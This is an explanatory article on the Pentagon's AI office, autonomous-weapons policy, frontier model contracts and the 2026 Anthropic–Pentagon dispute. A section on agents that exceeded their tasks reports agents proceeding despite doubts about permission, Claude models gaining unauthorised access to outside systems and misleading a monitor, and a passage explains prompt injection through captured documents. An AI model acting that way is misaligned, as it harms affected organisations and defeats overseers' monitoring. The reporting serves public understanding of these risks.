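# The Pentagon's AI office and the debate over frontier AI safety in military use

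## The Pentagon's AI office and its rules on autonomous weapons before the 2025 contracts

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the central AI office of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025 the office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The contracts started a debate about how far the military can rely on such models, how much human judgment the use of force requires, and whether a supplier may limit what the military does with its product. The Pentagon already had a policy relevant to human judgment, Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It governs autonomy in weapon systems but does not cover most other military software.

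According to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024), the deputy secretary of defense created the CDAO in a memorandum of 8 December 2021 by merging the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the office of the Chief Data Officer and the Office of Advancing Analytics. The new office was operating by 1 February 2022. It supports the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the office as responsible for speeding up the adoption of AI across military and business functions. Under Directive 3000.09 it also issues guidance on how to test AI in weapons, a job that can conflict with speeding up adoption.

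At first the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025, a month after the contracts, the Pentagon moved it under the under secretary for research and engineering. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) recounts that some analysts warned the move could bury the department's AI work. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, said it let the office work faster. The move also placed the CDAO under one of the three officials who decide whether a new autonomous weapon may enter development.

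On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after an executive order of 29 September told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the order gives the new term the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, and the office's programs continue. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's public website now lists only two of its leaders and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven program.

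### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the original directive on 21 November 2012. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It applies to the Pentagon's organisations, including the armed services and combatant commands, and places no duties on their suppliers.

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon stays in this class even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time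 the shot and steer the munition on its final approach. Some homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous, provided their crews use them in a way that makes the seeker likely to find only the selected targets.

A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but the directive treats all tanks of a given model as a class of targets. So an officer who sends a weapon to destroy any tank of that model within ten square kilometres has not selected a target in the directive's sense, and the weapon is autonomous.

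The directive's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", but it sets more concrete conditions. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and switch its functions on and off. Anyone who authorises or operates it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, when deciding where, when and against what to release the weapon.

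Testing rules apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the Pentagon buys it. The responsible service or agency must verify the hardware and software, then test the system in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon contains AI, they must also confirm that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. After later changes to the system, they must test it again to make sure the safety features still work.

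The directive does not specify what level of risk or reliability a weapon must meet, though. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for both, and its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". According to the glossary, this does not mean the lowest possible risk, since a weapon could achieve that by never engaging a target.

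Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first review is by the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and keeps failures unlikely, and that there are test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the reviewers check for tests under realistic conditions, adequate training, proof that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly, and a completed legal review. A later version must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or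 targets are so different that it falls outside the earlier approval.

Weapons that fit one of these descriptions skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or saturation attacks, and that engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by engaging only materiel
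- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel

In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers only that review, so the testing rules and the requirement of human judgment would still apply.

The policy neither prohibits nor permits any type of system and only identifies which ones need extra scrutiny, as an article in Lawfare explains, but people have often mistaken this procedure for a ban. A former official from the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the building believed autonomous weapons were forbidden, while advocacy groups outside seemed to think the department was stockpiling them. The reviewers can refuse a particular weapon, but it is hard to know whether they ever have. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites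 a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. In October 2023, Pentagon officials still declined to discuss which weapons the review had covered (DefenseScoop 2023). There is therefore no public case that shows outsiders how the reviewers interpret "appropriate."

### The 2023 revision and the order for another

The 2023 revision made the policy longer and clearer without making it much stricter. Breaking Defense reported that the document grew from 15 pages to 24, adding the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, a flow chart of the review, and a working group to support the reviewers, but found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that the update was "not a major policy change". Some of the changes were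 administrative. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the revision, pointed out that the old text assigned duties to an under secretary whose post no longer existed.

The 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon dropped the word "human", but its meaning did not change. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 definition has only "operator", which the glossary of the 2023 text defines as a person.

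The 2023 version of the directive was still in force when the CDAO signed the July 2025 contracts and when President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the order, a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, so that the policy would keep up with AI. The deadline was 3 September 2026, but it is uncertain whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

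### A drone and a language model

Suppose an armed drone flies to an area where an enemy brigade is operating, searches for a certain model of tank, and attacks the first one it finds. The drone is an autonomous weapon because it selects the individual tank itself, even though its operator chose the area and the kind of target. No exemption applies, since the drone uses lethal force and is not defending a base, a ship or another vehicle, so it needs senior approval before development and again before fielding. If the operator had picked one tank on a screen and the drone had only homed in on it, the drone would be semi-autonomous and would not need senior review.

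Suppose a language model reads intelligence reports and ranks forty possible targets. An officer goes through the list, approves six, and passes them to aircrews. The model is a decision-support system, which means it informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. It cannot fire anything. The directive covers only weapon systems, so the model needs no senior review and is not subject to the directive's testing rules. If engineers built the same model into a weapon's targeting system, the testing rules would apply. The weapon would still count as semi-autonomous, and be exempt from senior review, as long as an operator selected the targets.

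The directive therefore requires senior review for the drone but not for the language model, because the drone makes the final selection. Yet the language model may have more influence on who dies. It shapes the officer's choice across forty targets, and an officer short of time may approve the top of the list without much checking, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The directive's classification depends on whether an operator selected the target, regardless of how carefully the operator did so.

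Other rules still apply to the language model, including the law of war and the AI ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. Under one of those principles, the department's AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses. This standard is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because users can give it tasks that nobody listed in advance.

The June 2026 order drew attention to this gap. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. The directive does require the services to test AI inside weapons, but the report is right about a model that only advises. CSIS proposes closing the gap by treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The language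 model in the example would then be part of a weapon, and the officer's approval might no longer exempt it from senior review.

Noah Tan (2026) proposes a more modest change in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security on 24 July. He observes that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed the problem. He would update the existing definitions but keep their basic structure. This approach has some merit, because asking who selects the target still classifies the drone correctly. That question is much less useful for software that narrows a person's choices before the selection.

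### The dispute over "appropriate"

Arms-control advocates object instead to the standard itself. The Arms Control Association, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, want binding law to require "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch accepted that the 2023 directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes, but judged it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with Human Rights Watch, warned that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop. That is plausible. If many officials had believed that autonomous weapons were forbidden, a clear route to approval would encourage them to build some. Supporters of the revision would probably agree and consider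 this a benefit.

Defenders of the directive reply that a flexible word can cover different weapons and settings, which call for different degrees of control. The exemptions illustrate this. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, and the targets are missiles, not people. If a person had to approve each interception, the crew could lose the ship. A drone that hunts for vehicles near a town gives its commander more time and puts more bystanders in danger, so it makes sense to require more human control.

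This is a good argument against requiring approval of every strike, but a weaker one against meaningful human control, which need not take that form and could also vary with the setting. The advocates' phrase is also vague. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls "meaningful" overly vague and far too contentious, and proposes "mindful" control, based on deliberate, conscious judgment. By that standard, it would matter whether the officer with the ranked list had actually thought about the six targets.

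Both words are vague, so the larger disagreement is probably about who gets to interpret them. Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own policy. Its leaders interpret it, mostly in private, and a president can order a new version within 90 days. A treaty would take the rule out of their control. According to the Harvard clinic, the United States is among the countries that have resisted negotiating one in diplomatic talks held since 2014. In 2026 the directive gained some force outside the department when OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon cited it. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that in June of that year Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force by law.

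## The 2025 contracts and the evidence on whether the models are reliable enough

### What the CDAO bought

OpenAI won the first of the four contracts in June 2025. According to the Pentagon notice on HigherGov, a database of government contracts, it was worth $200 million and covered prototypes of frontier AI for warfighting and office work. On 14 July the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The CDAO (2025) wanted the four companies to help it develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", but did not name the areas.

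Each contract has a spending ceiling of $200 million. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the start. At the end of March 2026, the HigherGov record still showed about $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling, although the Pentagon had extended the work by a year, to June 2027. The four companies would receive the full $800 million only if the CDAO took up every option in every contract, which Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) pointed out is not guaranteed.

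OpenAI's award is a prototype "other transaction agreement", a type of contract exempt from most federal purchasing rules. Agencies use it to try out a technology quickly before deciding whether to buy more. Some of the uses OpenAI suggested were fairly ordinary. GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* mentions analysing purchasing data and supporting cyber defence.

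The important word in the CDAO's announcement is "agentic", which describes a system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction between steps. A chatbot could draft a plan for resupplying a base. An agent could also look up the stock in a database, place the order and book the trucks. Someone can still spot a chatbot's mistake in the draft, but an agent may have acted on its mistake before anyone looks.

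### From prototypes to everyday use

Most of the Pentagon's staff first got access to these companies' models through GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial AI tools that opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, promised that three million employees, service members and contractors would have AI on their desktops by the end of that week. Early users had mixed reactions, but DefenseScoop (2026) found that by April 2026 all five of the Pentagon's armed services had made GenAI.mil their preferred system.

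The number of users rose from 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Michael blamed the slow start on confusion about where to find the tool and what people could use it for. "The rules were unclear, so we just blew through that," he said. Fortune (2026) reported that the platform had 1.7 million users by the end of August. These figures count people who have tried the tools and don't measure how often the answers were right.

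On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its enterprise generative AI portal. Officials had planned to include Anthropic's Claude too, but the dispute over contract terms prevented this. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the new tools were cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and that the Pentagon meant ChatGPT for document-heavy work such as planning, logistics and administration. The clearance concerns how securely a system stores and processes data, so a cleared model can still give wrong answers.

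The CDAO's July 2025 announcement also described putting generative models inside the Maven Smart System, where a mistake could do much more harm than one in a travel form because it could affect a decision to attack.

### How errors arise and add up

A language model generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, and a likely sentence can be false. A false statement that the model presents as fact is called a hallucination. An analyst who asks for a summary of ten intelligence reports might get a claim that appears in none of them, stated as confidently as the rest. In a 2025 report for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco and colleagues warn that models can also make up justifications for their errors, which can make users more willing to accept bad advice. This makes automation bias a bigger danger, particularly for an officer under stress.

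The problem is harder in war because good data is scarce. Combat is rare, and commanders often have inaccurate information about both their own forces and the enemy's. AI systems also tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. The CSET report also separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate where a shell will land, but it has no comparable basis for predicting what an enemy commander will do next, even if its answer looks precise.

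An enemy can also deliberately corrupt a model's inputs. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* warns that adversarial data can distort decisions in unpredictable ways. An enemy that knows a model is reading its radio traffic can broadcast false messages, as it might to fool a human analyst. Language models also receive their instructions and their reading material as the same kind of input, so a model may obey an instruction hidden in a captured document as if its user had written it. An agent with access to other software could then take an action the enemy chose.

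An agent is more likely to make an error in a longer task. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time, errors at different steps are independent, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. It then has about a 60% chance of completing a 50-step task correctly (0.99^50) and about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task. To complete 50-step tasks correctly 99% of the time, it could make only about one error in every 5,000 steps.

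Checking can greatly improve these odds. If a reviewer catches half of the errors in time to correct them, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of success rises to 78%.

| Share of errors caught and corrected at each step | Chance that all 50 steps are right |
|---|---|
| None | about 60% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.5% |

Automation bias also weakens step-by-step review. If a reviewer catches 90% of errors at first but only half after months of mostly good output, the chance of success drops from 95% to 78%, even though the model has not changed. Checking every step also uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. A team could check only the finished result, but it would then have to redo about 40% of the tasks, and it could not take back a message the agent had already sent.

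In practice, errors are not independent. They may cluster in a few difficult tasks, in which case more than 60% of tasks would be free of errors. But a second AI model that checks the first may miss the errors the first one made, so its real catch rate could be lower than it appears. The 60% figure is an illustration, not an estimate for any military system. It helps explain why Anthropic cited reliability in its early 2026 argument against fully autonomous weapons.

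### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, also tested how models make decisions in a crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and the options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

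By Payne's count, 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear use. The count covers every action at or above that level, including threats of strategic strikes, so actual use may have been somewhat rarer. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when they were losing. Their mildest action was returning to the starting position.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by randomly escalating some actions. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war.

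GPT-5.2 also changed the most under time pressure. In games without a deadline, it mostly held back and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won 75% of its matches, and its median peak on Payne's escalation scale rose from 175 to 900 out of 1,000. A tester who ran only the games without a deadline would have thought the model was cautious. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain some of the change, but Payne's advice to test models with and without time pressure still seems right.

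The game's rules probably encouraged escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Escalation had a drawback, because fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a player who kept holding back would tend to lose territory. The prompts also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and very tolerant of risk. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and the companies have since released newer models.

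Earlier studies had broadly similar results. According to Payne's summary, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by the scenario's wording.

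It is hard to say what these results mean for the Pentagon's actual uses. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model may treat the crisis as a game. Payne's models also had no staff to question them and no commander who could refuse. He notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Summarising reports or comparing supply routes for an officer is a very different task, and these games did not measure how often a model would get it wrong.

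### Agents that exceeded their tasks

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which their agents had affected real computer systems. The problem was mostly that an agent pursued its task in ways nobody had authorised.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 incidents involving rogue AI by mid-October. Most took place in May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In two cases, the agent's written reasoning raised the question of whether it had permission or was acting ethically, but the agent went ahead. In one of these, the AI model that graded the agent's work did not consistently mark the conduct as a problem. OpenAI had by then warned more than 100 organisations about activity linked to its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows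 as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI says it has since cut off live internet access during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring.

Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic had also switched off some safeguards that its released models have, which is standard for such tests. It concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and to continue the task even when this could cause harm. Its audits before release had not found misalignment this severe.

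The company then recreated part of the situation in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about the lower figure because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. A separate Anthropic report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), described milder cases, some on US government agency websites. The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

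These cases do not show that military agents will behave the same way. The incidents in Anthropic's security tests began with instructions to carry out a cyberattack, which few users of GenAI.mil will give. The company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity, though most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to reach an outside system. Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* similarly says that harmful behaviour in staged tests is not evidence that released models are malicious.

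The cases are still relevant to what the CDAO wants to build, because a customer who lets an agent work with little supervision needs to find out quickly when it oversteps. OpenAI often took months to find out, even with full access to its own models and records. Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents and found that they would have missed the most serious one, because the model's reasoning misled the monitor into concluding that nothing was real. The arithmetic above is valid only if a checker judges a step independently, and that isn't the case if the agent's own account of the step can mislead the checker.

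### Testing and the case for speed

Two think tanks proposed ways to catch such problems earlier. Josh Wallin's *Safe and Effective*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published four months before the July contracts, covers test and evaluation, the military's process for finding out whether a system works as intended in realistic conditions. CNAS (2025) lists eight recommendations from it. Wallin wants contracts to require suppliers to share more about how they designed their systems. He would also place operators with developers early on and have program managers, testers and operators talk to each other from the start. His other recommendations are common simulation tools, wider safety rules for tests, ways to identify which AI systems raise new problems, systems that operators can understand, and measurable tests of whether a system meets the Pentagon's principles for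 responsible AI.

The CSET report focuses more on how military units use a system once they have it. It recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where their staff may use a decision-support system, and that operators involved in lethal operations pass an exam. It also recommends that units undergo regular certification, appoint an officer responsible for AI, and record errors and near misses as they already do for accidents. Keeping these records would take few resources and would provide evidence on real use that war games cannot. The exam and certification might also help keep reviewers alert, although a person who passes an exam can still stop checking carefully months later.

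Critics say the Pentagon is short of the testers and standards needed for all of this. It lacks standard, comprehensive benchmarks for AI safety, especially for open-ended uses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said proper testing usually takes much longer than the timescales of the four contracts. She also criticised the Pentagon for cutting its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in half. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, warned that many of that office's most experienced staff were being pushed out just as software development was speeding up. Both men used to run the office, so they know its work well but might also be expected to defend it.

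The Pentagon answers that delay has its own risks. An official told Vincent that the department was moving at "wartime speed" to deploy new capabilities "faster than our adversaries can adapt". *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, published by Marine Corps University, similarly argues that forces must be able to act effectively before their opponents do, and that superiority in AI will help them do it. Companies also now replace their models within months, so a year of tests might end with the approval of a model that is no longer in use.

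Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, is wary of this reasoning. At the launch of Wallin's report, he said that rushing to field AI before China does would lead commanders to discover in battle that "systems don't work as intended". He also said that an enemy will try to counter whatever the Pentagon fields. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his remarks in *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. The need for speed better justifies putting a chatbot on office computers, where people can find its faults with little harm, than putting an agent into a system that helps choose targets.

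A stronger argument for the models is that people make mistakes too. Tired staff officers misread reports and copy coordinates wrongly, and they can be as overconfident as the models. An officer who made an error in 2% of steps would complete an unchecked 50-step task correctly only 36% of the time, compared with about 60% for the agent in the earlier example. In that case, rejecting the agent because it isn't perfect would mean keeping the less reliable option.

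But the comparison has to consider the kinds of error as well as the number. Different officers tend to make different mistakes, and a colleague can often catch them. A fault in a widely used model can appear in thousands of offices at once, and an enemy who learns how to fool one copy has probably learned how to fool the rest. Judging whether a model is reliable enough for a given job therefore requires comparing it with the existing staff on the same work, preferably while someone tries to deceive both.

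## The dispute over "any lawful use", January to March 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for two purposes. It argued that Claude was too unreliable for one and that the other would be wrong even where it was legal. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not make either decision.

### From a contract term to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing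 these restrictions and could not see what the Pentagon typed into the model.

Emil Michael read the AI companies' contracts after he took charge of the CDAO in August 2025. He told Pirate Wires (2026), an online magazine, that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions", including a ban on planning missile or bomb strikes. That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

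On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, extended the demand to every supplier. In his AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July. This language lets the Pentagon use a model for any purpose the law allows, without further limits from the supplier. Defense One (2026) explained that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general. Hegseth also told staff to accept that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave quite as people intend.

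Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, from December to early March. On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

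He said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the department exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from its contractors' work on them. He said the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

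Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

President Trump responded at 3:47 pm the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day for use of its models on classified systems.

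The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's sensitive systems and from contractors' work on them, but it did not bar contractors from using Claude elsewhere. Microsoft told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that its lawyers thought it could keep offering Claude to every customer except the Pentagon. Hegseth relied on two laws, one limited to national security systems and a broader one from 2018 on government purchases of information technology. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." That he was still negotiating suggests he did not believe Anthropic might sabotage its model.

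### Anthropic's two arguments

Amodei opposed fully autonomous weapons mainly because, he said, frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power them. He accepted that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve the models, but said the Pentagon had not accepted.

A sufficiently reliable model would meet most of this objection, although Amodei also wanted oversight and safeguards that he said did not yet exist. The harder question is who decides when a model is ready. Directive 3000.09 already requires the services to test any AI they put into a weapon, so the Pentagon could reasonably say that it has its own process. Anthropic argued in an email of 15 January that its limits came from knowing how its models behave and fail. A developer learns things in training that a customer's testers may miss, but it knows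 much less about the weapon and the battlefield. The earlier proposals from CNAS and CSET for closer testing and better training of operators would help with this problem, whoever makes the final decision.

US agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, and no team of analysts could combine them for the whole population. Amodei argued that a powerful model could assemble them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, and that such surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up". Improving the model would not resolve this objection, because a better model would make the surveillance more effective. The objection would end only if the law or Anthropic's position changed.

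Anthropic also had a reliability concern about surveillance. It told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A better model could fix that, but the concern about deliberate mass surveillance would remain.

Michael thought both issues were "red herrings". He told Pirate Wires that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale, so it made no sense for them to object when the Pentagon did the same. But unlike a company, a government can detain or prosecute the people whose records it compiles. Michael also said the Pentagon was not the FBI and that domestic surveillance was not its business.

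### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argued that an unelected software supplier should not have the authority to restrict lawful military uses. Voters elect a president, who appoints the officials responsible for the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws they must follow. A senior official told Axios that the military would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting a lawful use. Michael said in a podcast interview, transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), that when the Pentagon buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed, the maker does not tell the Pentagon where to fly it.

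The analogy works better against the restriction on surveillance than against the one on autonomous weapons. Aircraft makers tell their customers how fast a plane can safely fly and how much it can carry. Anthropic's reliability argument about autonomous weapons resembles that kind of limit, but its argument about surveillance concerns what the customer uses the product for.

Michael also described how hard the restrictions would be to apply in combat. He asked Anthropic's negotiators to imagine hundreds of drones descending on a base at night, too many for people to stop, and an AI-guided laser that could destroy them. He said they were willing to make an exception. By his account, he then asked about a hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond, and they told him to call whenever he needed an exception. Anthropic called this account "patently false", while Michael said that 20 people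 in the room could confirm it. His broader point, that no official could list in advance every exception a department of three million people might need, holds whichever account is right.

The Pentagon was less consistent about whether it wanted the uses Anthropic prohibited. According to Zeale, a news site, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote on 26 February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's restrictions would have limited the military little. But Michael told Pirate Wires a week later that shooting down missiles from space would require automation, because nobody could station people there to aim and fire in time.

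Michael set out the formal rationale for the designation in a four-page memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the appeals court's opinion, reports that he also pointed to the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds.

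Michael's suspicion came partly from the 3 January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. The military carried it out with help from Palantir, whose software used Claude. Afterwards, an Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir how the model had been used. Michael took the question as a hint that Anthropic might withdraw Claude or add a restriction in the middle of an operation it disliked. Anthropic said it had held only routine technical discussions with its partners. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the military's use of Claude in the raid.

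Anthropic had a strong reply to the fear of sudden sabotage. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot change it or shut it down. To alter its behaviour, the company would have to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

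The reply is weaker against a slower version of the same worry. Hegseth's January strategy aims to have suppliers' newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon would therefore keep replacing Claude with new versions trained on Anthropic's principles, and would have only a few weeks to find out what each one refused to do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem, but an officer in the middle of an operation might not have time for that.

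Michael also worried about the model's values. Semafor reported that he said on the All-In podcast that Claude might have a "policy bias" and that he did not want Lockheed Martin to use it to design weapons. But every supplier shapes its models through training, so this was little reason to replace Anthropic with OpenAI unless the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more.

### What OpenAI's clause permits

OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) to show that the Pentagon had accepted all three.

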